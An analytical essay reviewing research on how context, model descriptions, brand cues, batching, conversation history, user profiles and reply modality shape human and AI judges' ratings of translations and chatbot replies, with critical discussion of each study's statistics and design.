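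Before using the model, the oversold group gave it an average of 4.21 out of 5 for usefulness and ease of use, against 3.96 in the undersold group. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. After the three tasks, the oversold group's ratings fell and the undersold group's rose. Morabito and colleagues say that the gap narrowed but didn't close, without stating how much of it remained. Any remaining gap is more striking than it looks, because the oversold group had the weaker models on average. (Nobody can oversell the best model in a family.)

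GPT-5 scored participants' work on four criteria per task, from 1 to 5. People with better models produced better work, but the description they had read made no significant difference. The quality of someone's work also didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed, with correlations of −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for intelligence. Much better predictors were whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50, respectively) and how their confidence about doing the tasks with it had changed (0.47 and 0.36).

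The study's weak point is its measure of quality. To check GPT-5's scores, three members of the researchers' lab rated 54 submissions for each task. The average correlation between two raters was only 0.298, and GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.301 with the average of the three. With raters this inconsistent, the averages from two groups of three would correlate at about 0.56. Correcting for that noise suggests that GPT-5's scores would correlate at about 0.4 with the average of a very large group. If people's opinions tracked quality with a correlation of 0.3, the study would have measured a correlation of only about 0.12, which is too small to be significant with 162 participants. This calculation is rough, and averaging over three tasks should make the quality scores somewhat better than it implies. Still, the results don't rule out that opinions partly followed quality.

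The lab members also had less context than GPT-5. They rated how persuasive each message to the employer was without seeing the job advert, which GPT-5's instructions included. Morabito and colleagues considered the criteria independent of the advert, but an employer who asked for sales experience would presumably find a message more persuasive if it mentioned some. Raters agreed less about the messages (0.280) than about the pictures (0.387), for which they could see the target image. However, they agreed least about the acronyms (0.226), even though they could see the letters, so the missing advert may not be the main reason they agreed less about the messages.

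Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including the data behind public leaderboards, partly measure expectations. Their evidence applies better to satisfaction surveys and in-product ratings than to blind comparisons, because participants knew the supposed name of the model they were rating. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' choices between two replies, hides the models' names until people have voted. Morabito and colleagues point out that hiding names helps only if people can't recognise a model from its style.

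### One sentence about a product

A single added sentence can change a rating. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each of 1,195 people rated the creativity of one product from 1 to 7. Some read only what the product did and how it worked. Others also read one sentence about its brand, its mass-market appeal, how fashionable it was, its social approval or the credibility of its source. Six AI judges rated the same descriptions.

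The added sentence raised people's ratings by an average of 0.18 points and AI judges' ratings by 0.01. Fashionability had the largest effect on people (0.33 points), followed by brand (0.29) and mass-market appeal (0.16). Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference between people and AI judges for social approval and credibility.

Evaluability may explain part of this. People who see only one unfamiliar gadget can't easily judge how creative it is, but they can easily understand that it comes from a prestigious brand. The effect on ordinary raters may be smaller than 0.18 points, though, because people shown an extra sentence stayed in the sample only if they could identify it afterwards, which removed many who had skimmed past it.

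The result for AI judges may not apply to all models or all kinds of information. Most of the six judges were smaller, cheaper models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Morabito and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yiteng Sun and others, which found that cues about expected quality bias both AI judges and people.

### Are these just biases?

A developer could conclude from these findings that raters should see only the output. The argument would be that ratings shift because people are suggestible, so the shifts are not evidence that acceptability depends on the task. One way to test this argument is to ask, for each piece of information, whether it could change how well the same output serves the same user.

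The rest of the batch can change a reply's rating, but it usually doesn't change how good the reply is. A reply to a medical question doesn't become less useful because the rater has just read three better ones. Batches can also produce a false interaction between the task and a feature such as hedging. If raters see hedged medical replies among weak ones and hedged slogans among strong ones, hedging will appear to suit medicine better, even if the task has no effect. The reply of quality 6 gained a full point just from the replies around it, nearly as much as the 1.2 points that hedging added in the invented medical example. Showing replies in random order prevents this false interaction. In a separate study, Lyu and colleagues had AI judges rate 1,103 ideas five times, shuffling the ideas into new batches of 25 each time.

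There is an exception when the user will also see the alternatives. A copywriter who asks for ten slogans and keeps the best one has to compare all ten, so the other nine are part of the task.

Knowing how good or bad outputs for a task can be helps a rater judge how well an output provides what the user wants, but the rater has to learn what the user wants separately. The rater's sense of this range has to come from examples of the same task, since examples of good medical replies would give a rater the wrong standard for slogans.

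A model's name can be evidence about the output, though it also gives no information about the task. A rater who can't check a medical answer can reasonably trust it more if it comes from a model with a better record. That could help a patient decide what to believe. But when the ratings are meant to compare models, raters should not see the names, because each model's reputation would then affect the result that is supposed to test it.

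Whether information about a product's brand or market position is relevant depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues argue that status should not influence judgements of a research proposal's originality, while a company choosing which product to develop may reasonably consider whether people will accept it.

The objection therefore supports hiding cues such as model names from raters, but not hiding the user's request, because the request can change which output is better. The experiments on batches, model descriptions and brands didn't vary what the user wanted, so they can't show how much that matters. To measure it, researchers would have to tell some raters the user's purpose and withhold it from others.

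## Giving raters the conversation and the user's purpose

Several research groups have given context to some raters and withheld it from others. In translation, the context is the rest of the document. In dialogue, it is the earlier conversation. For a chatbot's reply to a vague request, it can be a description of what the user wants.

### Translations rated by the sentence and by the article

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested whether raters would see a difference if they read whole articles.

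They gave professional translators the same human and machine translations, either as single sentences in random order or as whole articles of about eight sentences, and asked which version was better. Some translators also saw the Chinese source and judged adequacy, meaning which version expressed its meaning better. Others saw only the two English versions and judged fluency, meaning which was better English. These are the numbers of choices for each version, without ties:

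| Question | Text shown | Chose human | Chose machine | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Adequacy | Articles | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| Fluency | Sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| Fluency | Articles | 99 | 44 | 69% |

With ties included, the machine's share fell from 50% on single sentences to 37% on whole articles for adequacy, and from 32% to 22% for fluency. Raters had no significant preference for either version's adequacy on single sentences, which matches Hassan's result, but they significantly preferred the human version on whole articles.

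Some errors are hard to see in a single sentence. One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A reader who sees only one of the two WeChat names has little reason to object, but a reader of the whole article may think it describes several apps.

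Context may not explain the fluency result, though. Raters judging an article judge about eight sentences at once, so a small advantage in each sentence adds up even if they ignore how the sentences fit together. If the version that won more sentences always won the article, a 62% preference per sentence would become about 74% per article (assuming the sentences are independent), more than the 69% observed. Adding up sentences can't explain the adequacy result, because raters slightly preferred the machine on single sentences. That result is better evidence that context matters, although agreement between raters was low, with kappas from 0.13 to 0.32.

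The system also translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep a name consistent. Current language models can read the whole document first and presumably make fewer such errors.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has moved towards showing raters more of the document. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) compared two of its rating methods. Raters who saw the entire document spent up to 68% longer on each segment and agreed more with each other in their document ratings. But averaging their segment scores approximated those document ratings reasonably well, and raters rarely went back to change a segment's score.

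By 2025, raters for most language pairs saw several segments of a document at once, along with a video for speech or a screenshot for social media posts, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). For each segment, usually a paragraph, raters marked errors as minor or major and then gave a score from 0 to 100. A system's result was the average of its segment scores. Raters saw much of the document but did not score it as a whole.

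Literary texts got the highest scores that year, which surprised the organisers. This may be partly because they had selected the news and social media texts for difficulty, but not the stories. Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that marking errors may reward translations that are technically correct but lose the author's voice.

### Problems that raters notice but don't score

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this procedure by making some documents incoherent. Ten professional translators rated English-to-Korean translations by nine systems and one human. They saw each segment alone, in a coherent document translated entirely by one system or the human, or in a mixed document that combined segments from different translations. A mixed document kept the original content and order, but its terminology, names and formality could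 change between paragraphs.

The 18,420 ratings, on a scale of 100, averaged 85.6 for isolated segments, 86.1 for coherent documents and 86.9 for mixed ones. Mixed documents should have scored lowest if raters had penalised incoherence. In a paired comparison, the upper limit of the 90% confidence interval put coherent documents 0.04 points above mixed ones. Raters marked about the same number of errors in both, and no more near the joins between segments.

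The incoherence was noticeable. In a separate check, three raters compared 102 pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that read like the work of a single consistent translator. They picked the coherent passage 87.3% of the time.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the rating method is at fault, because raters who score each segment have nowhere to record a problem between segments. That is plausible, but in their check they asked which passage was more consistent, not which was better. Raters may have noticed the inconsistencies and thought them unimportant. Asking which whole passage was the better translation, as Läubli and colleagues did with articles, would help to tell these explanations apart.

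The results for rankings are less certain than those for average scores. Kendall's tau between the rankings from coherent documents and those from mixed documents was 0.78, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.91. The interval extends well below 0.667, which Kim and colleagues set as the minimum for acceptable agreement.

Some evidence also suggests that coherent context changed individual scores without moving the average. A translation's score from isolated segments explained 52% of the variance in its score from mixed documents, but only 20% of the variance in its score from coherent ones. Differences in noise may explain part of this gap, however. Each system's segments were spread over several mixed documents, so its scores there probably came from more raters and were less noisy.

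The Wikipedia experiments on sentences had a similar limit. Raters read a passage, but nobody asked them whether the sentence belonged in it. Raters who see the context may not use it in their scores.

Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that systems would receive extra instructions on how the user wants the text translated, so an accurate translation could still fail to follow them. Some instructions would ask systems to keep a writer's emotional style, such as the stretched-out "yuhuuuuuu". WMT (2026) also planned a contrastive human evaluation, in which raters compare translations with one another.

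### Rating one turn of a conversation

A single turn of a conversation can be harder to judge alone than a sentence from a news article, because users often leave out what they have already said. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, measured how much of the conversation raters need. They used 40 dialogues in which one person looks for a film and another recommends some. (Both were people, although the study calls the recommender a system.)

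Crowd workers rated one of the recommender's turns from each dialogue after seeing none, some or all of the conversation before it. For relevance, they judged whether the recommended film met the user's preferences. For usefulness, they rated the turn as very, somewhat or not useful to the user. Workers rating usefulness also saw the user's next message, because a user can dislike a film that matches their stated taste.

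Raters who saw no earlier conversation gave higher ratings on both questions. Siro and colleagues suggest that these raters lacked evidence against the recommendation. If the user's latest message asks only for something similar, a rater who doesn't know what came before can't tell that the film is a poor match. A developer who approves replies that reach a set score would therefore approve more of them if raters saw less of the conversation.

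Agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, changed differently for the two questions:

| Earlier conversation shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Raters agreed more on relevance when they had more context, but they agreed least on usefulness when they saw all of it. Siro and colleagues attribute the low agreement on usefulness to cases where the history conflicts with the user's next message. For example, the recommender may repeat a film that has already come up, and the user may then say they'll watch it. A rater who sees only the user's reply will call the recommendation useful, while one who has read the whole dialogue has a reason to mark it down. Raters who see both have to decide which matters more, without guidance from the question.

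These differences are uncertain because the study had only 40 dialogues. At that sample size, a kappa of this size from two raters typically has a standard error of about 0.1, so the drop from 0.68 to 0.56 could easily be chance. The study tested whether each kappa was above zero, but not whether the kappas differed from one another.

The changes in the ratings themselves are more convincing. Relevance labels given without context matched those given with full context for only 61% of the responses. A kappa of 0.53 on a yes-or-no question means that two raters with the same information agreed at least 76% of the time, so a change of raters alone would probably not produce so many mismatches. Usefulness labels matched for just 15% of the responses. Labels picked at random from the three options would match a third of the time, so the usefulness labels must have moved in a consistent direction,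 as the more favorable ratings without context also suggest.

Siro and colleagues then tested shorter substitutes for the full conversation. They gave new raters only the turn and one of three aids. The first message in which the user asked for a film or stated a preference produced the highest agreement, with kappas of 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness. A summary by GPT-4 gave 0.60 and 0.63, and GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted gave 0.51 and 0.53. Some raters complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions.

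The user's own request worked well partly because people in these dialogues tend to keep the same preference throughout. If a user in a longer conversation starts by asking for a recipe and ends up planning a party, the first request could mislead every rater in the same way. The study had no ratings from the original users, so it can't show how much context produced the most accurate ratings.

### Requests that leave out what matters

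The film raters could find the user's wishes in the conversation, but many requests to chatbots come with no earlier conversation. A general answer to "Is coffee good for you?" might list coffee's benefits, but it could be unacceptable to someone with high blood pressure. Such a request is underspecified, meaning it lacks information that would change what counts as a good reply.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, looked for underspecified requests in five collections that researchers use to compare language models. GPT-4o labelled 76% of 3,580 requests as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and 2% as ambiguous, and a request could have more than one label. The problem looks much more common if open-ended requests count. "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" allows many good answers, but a rater can still tell a good summary from a poor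 one. "What is the best team in the league?" can't have a useful answer until somebody names the league.

Three AI models agreed that 1,881 of the requests, or 53%, needed more context. The models then wrote follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For a request to plan five days in Switzerland, the questions covered the traveller's budget, favourite activities and companions. The researchers had GPT-4o pick a consistent set of answers, one for each question. These formed a short profile of an imaginary user, with about nine questions and answers per request.

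People checked a sample of these profiles and judged about 76% of the questions important, although the models had approved all of them. About a quarter of what raters would later read about the user was therefore of doubtful relevance. The profiles also give raters more detail than most users would provide.

Malaviya and colleagues compared replies from three pairs of models under three conditions:

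- No context: the models saw only the request, and raters saw only the request and the two replies.
- Context for raters: the replies were the same, but raters also saw the user's profile.
- Context for models and raters: the models wrote new replies for that profile, and raters saw it too.

For each pair and condition, three people judged each of 100 examples, for a total of 2,700 ratings. They could choose either reply or call a tie. Separately, for each pair, five AI models other than the two being compared rated the replies.

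### Did raters agree more?

Agreement here is the average share of verdicts on an example that match the most common one. With three verdicts, an example scores 100% if all three match, about 67% if two match, and 33% if all three differ.

| Models compared | Raters | No context | Context for raters | Context for models and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash | People | 70.67% | 75.00% | 76.00% |
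| | AI judges | 68.03% | 78.34% | 74.51% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Llama-3.1-405B | People | 65.99% | 71.33% | 74.67% |
| | AI judges | 64.00% | 74.57% | 74.93% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Jamba-1.5-Large | People | 71.33% | 74.00% | 74.33% |
| | AI judges | 73.22% | 80.98% | 75.94% |

Human agreement rose for every pair, but only one rise was statistically significant, from 65.99% to 74.67% for Claude and Llama. In that comparison, both the replies and the raters' information had changed. When the replies stayed the same, human agreement still rose for all three pairs, by about four points on average, but no single rise was significant. A rough calculation that pools the three puts the average rise a little over two standard errors above zero, so context probably helped somewhat.

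Human raters' scores were low without context, between 66% and 71%. Three people who picked at random among the three verdicts would score 63% by this measure, and more if they rarely chose a tie.

Based on calculations from the published percentages, unanimous verdicts on the same replies rose from 77 to 93 out of 300 when raters saw the context, and three-way splits fell from 53 to 32. Even with a detailed profile of the user, all three raters agreed on fewer than a third of the examples.

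Malaviya and colleagues report larger gains from context on examples where one reply met more of the user's conditions than the other. With context, human agreement on this subset was between 77% and 83%. But the row that should give human agreement without context repeats the figures for the AI judges (68.03%, 64.00% and 73.22%), so the gains of 9 to 15 points compare people with AI judges. Using the human figures wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they cover all the examples, and replies that clearly differ may be easier to compare even without context. A fair test would need human agreement without context on the same subset.

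### Did context change which model won?

Malaviya and colleagues say that context can flip the ranking of two models. The win rates support this for AI judges, but for people they depend on what else changed. Each cell gives the percentage of examples won by the first model and then by the second, and the remaining examples were ties:

| Models compared | Context for | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
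| GPT-4o, Gemini | Nobody | 40.24 / 48.78 | 39.07 / 53.00 |
| | Raters | 40.86 / 50.54 | 53.69 / 46.04 |
| | Models and raters | 52.75 / 32.97 | 68.05 / 31.79 |
| Claude, Llama | Nobody | 58.75 / 37.50 | 47.36 / 47.07 |
| | Raters | 45.88 / 36.47 | 44.86 / 54.57 |
| | Models and raters | 55.55 / 24.44 | 75.29 / 24.49 |
| Gemma, Jamba | Nobody | 38.82 / 54.12 | 55.16 / 39.16 |
| | Raters | 36.67 / 50.00 | 46.65 / 52.91 |
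| | Models and raters | 49.43 / 34.48 | 63.89 / 35.93 |

When the replies stayed the same, adding context never changed which model people preferred overall. GPT-4o trailed Gemini by 40.24 to 48.78 without context and by 40.86 to 50.54 with it. Jamba stayed ahead of Gemma, and Claude stayed ahead of Llama, though Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9 as ties became more common.

GPT-4o and Gemma overtook their rivals in human ratings only when the models had written new replies for the user's profile. This suggests that GPT-4o used information about the user better than Gemini did, which is useful to someone choosing a model. But it doesn't show that people change their minds about a reply when they learn whom it is for, because the raters were judging different replies.

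The AI judges, by contrast, changed the winner for all three pairs when given context, even when the replies stayed the same, although Claude and Llama had been nearly tied before. With context, the AI judges favoured GPT-4o and Llama, while people who saw the same replies and profiles favoured Gemini and Claude. A developer who used AI judges to find out how context affects human preferences would have got the wrong answer for two of the three pairs.

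The human sample was too small to rule out a flip either. Excluding ties and split votes, about 70 to 85 examples per condition had a clear winner. In the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini, a rough 95% interval for the change in GPT-4o's share of those wins runs from a drop of about 16 points to a rise of about 15. A shift of 11 points, as seen with the AI judges, falls within that range.

An overall win rate can also stay the same while many individual verdicts change. If one model's default replies suit beginners and the other's suit experts, context will help each model on some requests and hurt it on others, and the effects can cancel out, as they nearly did in the hedging example. Counting how often the verdict on the same two replies changed would test the effect of context more directly than comparing win rates.

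### Context or a checklist?

Before giving an overall preference, raters who saw the context also went through the follow-up questions and marked whether each reply met the user's condition. With about nine questions and two replies, that is around 18 checks. Raters without context did not do these checks.

The checklist could have raised agreement on its own, because it makes people read both replies closely and gives them a shared method for judging them. It could also change what they value. If a reply fits the user's preferred length and tone but ignores their high blood pressure, it passes two checks out of three, though most people would presumably care more about the failure than the two passes. The experiment has no group that saw the user's profile without the checklist, so it can't separate the checklist's effect from the profile's.

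The AI judges also got new instructions along with the context. The prompt without context asked which response was better, while the prompt with context told them to check each of the user's answers and choose the response that "incorporates more of the constraints" and is the most relevant and complete. That may explain why they changed the winner so readily. Ties among AI judges fell from 5–8% to below 1%, as might happen if they were counting the conditions each response met, while ties among human raters became more common for two of the three pairs.

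Malaviya and colleagues also had human and AI raters explain each choice in writing, and used GPT-4o to classify the explanations. When raters had context, the share of explanations that relied on surface features such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and more explanations mentioned content. Part of that change follows from the instructions. The prompt told AI judges with context to say which aspects of the context the chosen response had handled better, and human raters had just checked the responses against those same aspects.

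A better design would use four groups of raters, given the user's profile, a checklist, both, or neither. The checklist-only group could check general points, such as whether the reply is accurate and complete. If agreement rose as much in that group as in the profile-only group, careful reading would explain much of the gain.

### The user whom a default reply suits

When a request says nothing about the user, the model still has to write for some kind of reader. Malaviya and colleagues asked Gemini-1.5-Pro to rate how relevant GPT-4o's default replies were to different kinds of user. The replies appeared to suit people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also seemed to suit people from Western cultures, people on middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults better than other groups.

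For three of these attributes, Malaviya and colleagues also collected human ratings on 25 requests each. The rank correlation between the human and AI ratings was 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income. The income finding is therefore weak, and the other two need to be checked with a larger human sample.

If the pattern holds, raters without context may not notice it. Most human raters in the main experiment came from the US and UK. If they imagine a user much like themselves, they may all miss that a reply is wrong for someone on a low income in another part of the world.

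## One feature judged across different tasks

Malaviya and colleagues gave their raters user profiles that changed many things at once, so their results can't show whether one feature gains or loses value when the task changes. Testing this requires keeping the feature the same and varying what the output is for. Few researchers have done so, and the most direct attempt concerns pictures, not text.

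### AI-enhanced figures in posts and papers

AI image tools can make a scientific figure look better, but they can also change what it appears to show. In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 95 people which changes they would accept. About half were visualization researchers or practitioners, and the rest were scientists who make or use such figures.

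Participants first judged fifteen alterations to a 3D scene of a teapot, on a display that alternated between the original and the altered version. They scored each alteration from 0 to 5, once as if a person had made it and once as if an AI had. When they imagined a person, moving the camera averaged 3.38, smoothing 3.27 and changing the shape 1.40. Every alteration scored lower when they imagined an AI, but the ranking stayed much the same.

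They then looked at pairs of plain and AI-enhanced figures, and scored from 0 to 4 how appropriate AI-enhanced figures would be for six uses:

| Use | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Social media post | 2.21 |
| Public talk | 2.11 |
| Press release | 1.91 |
| Conference presentation | 1.33 |
| Grant proposal | 1.33 |
| Research paper | 0.96 |

Ratings of AI-enhanced figures differ by 1.25 points, almost a third of the scale, between social media posts and research papers. With a pass mark of 2, the figures would be acceptable only in posts and talks.

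These scores show that the overall level changes with the use, but not whether the ranking of the alterations changes too. The stable ranking that Borkiewicz and colleagues report is of human and AI authorship. Nobody scored smoothing or lighting separately for a post and for a paper. The ranking could well differ, since dramatic lighting might help a public talk but not a paper, while smoothing out noise might matter in both.

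Some written comments suggest that judgments depend on the task. Participants found colour changes acceptable on the teapot but objected strongly to them in AI-made images of a planetary collision, where they couldn't trust the colours to represent the data. Adding features scored near the bottom, yet one participant would allow it if the addition had "no bearing on the interpretation of the primary dataset". However, these comments are about different pictures and are not scores for the same alteration in two uses.

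Each participant also scored all six uses, so they could see that the survey was about differences between the uses. As with Hsee's dictionaries, someone asked only about research papers might have given a different score.

### How much a longer reply gains

Text features are easier to study because a program can count words and phrases in thousands of replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) did this with PRISM, a public collection of conversations with AI models from late 2023. The study analysed 29,347 replies from 21 models to 1,396 people. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the person who wrote it rated every reply from 1 to 100. Because people rated replies to their own messages, they didn't have to guess what the replies were for.

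Comparing replies to the same message matters because different requests attract different replies. Suppose a user asks for a recipe and gets long replies that average 80 points, then asks for the capital of a country and gets short ones that average 60. Long replies score 20 points higher overall, even if the user didn't care about length either time. Chen and colleagues avoid this mistake by giving each conversation its own baseline:

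$$\text{rating} = b + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_{12} f_{12} + m + d + e$$

Each $f$ is one of twelve features of the reply, and the $w$ in front of it is its weight. The terms $m$ and $d$ adjust for which model wrote the reply and where it appeared on the screen, and $e$ is the remainder. The baseline $b$ accounts for everything the replies in a conversation share, including the request and how generous the rater is, so the weight of length comes only from differences between replies to the same message.

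The weights are in rating points per standard deviation, which is roughly the typical difference between a reply and the average reply to the same message. For five of the features, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the weight changed with the kind of conversation. Changes in brackets are not statistically significant:

| Feature | Average weight | Change on controversial topics | Change when the user's message is one standard deviation longer |
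|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | +1.68 | +1.38 |
| Relevance to the message | 3.69 | −1.43 | (−0.25) |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | (−0.54) | (+0.25) |
| Caution wording | 0.05 | (+0.41) | +0.49 |
| Refusal wording | −2.14 | +1.18 | (−0.06) |

Length has the largest weight, but its effect is modest. One standard deviation of length corresponds to about a tenth of the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst replies to a message. The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

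Longer replies may also have done well because most replies were short. The median was 57 words, and a length limit cut off about 13% of replies mid-sentence. Another 50 words could therefore complete a partial answer. Current models write much longer replies, so extra length is presumably worth less now and may sometimes count against a reply.

Later in each conversation, participants compared two replies from the same model, so differences between models cannot explain these ratings. Length still raised ratings and refusal wording still lowered them, but both weights were smaller (1.84 and −0.81).

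### What a controversial topic changes

Participants had three kinds of conversation: about anything they liked, about their values, or about a controversial topic. The changes in the table are differences between the controversial and free conversations, so they can't simply be added to the average weights. A rough calculation from the share of each kind gives a length weight of about 4.8 points in free conversations and 6.4 in controversial ones. Refusal wording lowers ratings by about 2.7 points in free conversations and 1.5 in controversial ones, while the weight on relevance falls from about 4.3 to 2.9. All three weights differ in size between the two kinds of conversation but keep the same sign.

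The smaller penalty for refusals makes sense because the measure counts phrases such as "as an AI" and statements that the model has no personal opinions. Someone who asks about immigration may think it fitting for a chatbot to say it has no opinion, while someone who asks for a recipe will find that useless. The drop for relevance is harder to interpret. Relevance here means how similar the reply is in meaning to the user's message, but a good reply to a one-sided message may have to bring in points the user left out.

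Caution wording is the only one of the five features whose weight might change sign. It covers phrases such as "seek professional advice" and "it is important to note", much like the hedging in the invented medical and slogan example. Its average weight is near zero but rises with the length of the user's message. Taken literally, the figures imply that caution lowers a reply's rating by about half a point when the message is short and raises it by about half a point when the message is long, a tiny effect on a 100-point scale. But the average would also be near zero if caution helped in some tasks and hurt in others, and message length is a poor guide to which tasks those are.

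Chen and colleagues call their analysis of context exploratory because they added it after writing their plan. They tested fifteen possible changes (five features, each against two kinds of conversation and message length). After a standard correction for multiple tests, the smaller refusal penalty just misses statistical significance, while the changes for length and relevance on controversial topics remain significant. The results are also correlations, and the study did not vary reply length at random, so longer replies may score higher because of the information they add rather than their length.

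Within each kind of conversation, the effect of length could still be the reverse of the average in some cases. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people give to length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people (here in units of each person's own spread of ratings). If these weights follow a normal curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies. For most features, the weight varied at least as much between conversations as between people. Length therefore probably lowers ratings in some conversations, but each conversation has at most four first replies, too few to tell which ones.

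### What people say they value

If raters knew in general terms what they wanted, a developer could ask them once and apply the answer to every task. We can test this with PRISM because its participants rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety before they talked to any model. Chen and colleagues matched seven of these attributes to features of the text. For example, someone who cares more than average about safety should give more weight to cautious wording.

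Participants' stated priorities barely predicted the weights. When a person ranked an attribute one standard deviation higher among their priorities, the weight of the matching feature was 0.09 points higher on average (standard error 0.08). Participants gave safety an average importance of 80.5 out of 100, yet cautious wording had almost no effect on their ratings.

People may still know what they want. The text measures were often poor, and caution wording had almost no relation to how safe participants thought a reply was. Chen and colleagues therefore also scored each model by how other participants had perceived its replies. On this measure, stated priorities mattered, with an average effect of 0.85 points. People who said they valued factuality tended to favour models that others found factual. But participants' general priorities did little to predict which wording, length or layout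 they would reward.

Specific complaints were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter replies in their written feedback on other conversations gave length less weight. But this feedback barely helped predict which of two replies a person would prefer. A model that ignored personal information got 65.8% of pairs right, and adding the written feedback raised that by 0.13 percentage points. No method of adding stated priorities produced a detectable improvement.

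### Friendly chatbots and practical tasks

Tone seems more likely than length to help in one task and hurt in another. A friendly chatbot might suit someone who wants to talk about a bad dream but annoy someone who needs directions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier findings on the effects of chatbot warmth as mixed and says these effects depend on context.

Friendliness helped when people needed directions. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine they had arrived in a foreign capital without their phone or documents and had to find their embassy on a map. Of the 312 who got help from a chatbot, half used a friendly version and half used a direct one that avoided small talk. Both versions gave the same route. On a scale from 19 to 133, satisfaction with the conversation was about 102 for the friendly version and 96 for the direct one.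 Users of the friendly version also found the embassy more often, 76% of the time compared with 62%.

Friendliness may not fully explain why more users succeeded with the friendly chatbot, because it also repeated its directions when users seemed confused, which would help in any tone. Even though more of them succeeded, users didn't rate it as significantly more helpful than the direct chatbot. A separate group of 158 people who followed plain written instructions, with no chatbot, did better than either chatbot group.

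More personality isn't always better within a single task. Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, had 150 people plan a day trip to New York with a chatbot that expressed five personality traits, including extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, at a low, medium or high level. People rated the medium version as more likeable and more intelligent than either of the others. They also rated it higher than the low version on trust, enjoyment and willingness to use it. The low version was a weak comparison, though, because it was meant to seem careless and anxious as well as reserved.

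A curve like this can be mistaken for an effect of the task. If a model's replies are already warm when people discuss their feelings but cold when they plan trips, making every reply warmer could lower ratings in the first task and raise them in the second. This could happen even if raters want the same level of warmth in both. To tell the difference, researchers need to test several levels of the feature in each task.

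*Watching AI Think* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, because it used the same style in two kinds of conversation, one about feelings and one about habits. People rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.71 on average when it displayed emotionally supportive "thinking" before replying, compared with 4.01 when it displayed none. This effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of conversation, and the displayed thoughts made no significant difference to how competent the chatbot seemed. However, warmth ratings don't show whether people would find the style equally acceptable in both kinds of conversation.

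Another approach is to let users choose the style. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 60 people discuss three things with a chatbot: stress over a deadline, a nightmare, and a team they had to lead. People set the chatbot's personality with eight sliders, each going from 1 to 5, and could keep adjusting them as they talked. The researchers then grouped people whose final settings were similar.

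For every task, the largest group of participants set the chatbot to be highly helpful and decent, but other preferences depended on the task. The largest group also wanted it to be engaging and profound for the nightmare task, but these traits didn't reach the researchers' cut-off of 3.5 for the task of leading a team. Participants consistently saw neuroticism and instability as the least relevant traits.

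People also disagreed about what suited the same task. In the deadline scenario, 47% were in a group that wanted a lively, engaging partner, and 38% were in a group whose only high setting was helpfulness. These two groups differed at least as much as the tasks did. The scenario was supposed to represent a request for information, but it described someone who felt overwhelmed and was losing sleep, so some people may have treated it as an emotional conversation. Because participants chose settings instead of rating fixed replies, the study shows what they expected to like, with some correction as they went along.

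### The same words read and heard

Whether people read or hear a reply can also affect how they rate it, even when the request and the words stay the same. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 user messages from PRISM, each with two replies, and turned the replies into speech. They had 94 people read the conversation leading up to the replies and then either read or listen to both. Each reply got about nine ratings as text and about nine as speech, on a scale from 1 to 100.

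The reply with the higher average rating in text also had the higher average in speech for only 53 of the 100 messages, about what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement is noise in the ratings. The average ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech. If people had the same preferences in both forms, and the gaps between paired replies were as reliable as the ratings themselves, the same reply should have won in both forms about 78% of the time. The gaps are probably less reliable, because two replies to one message are often about equally good, so the expected agreement is lower than 78%. Having a second group of readers rate the same replies would have shown how much lower.

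A statistical test that allows for differences between raters also found a real effect of speech, which moved preferences in different directions for different messages, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. These shifts didn't favour either reply overall, so an average over all 100 messages would have missed them.

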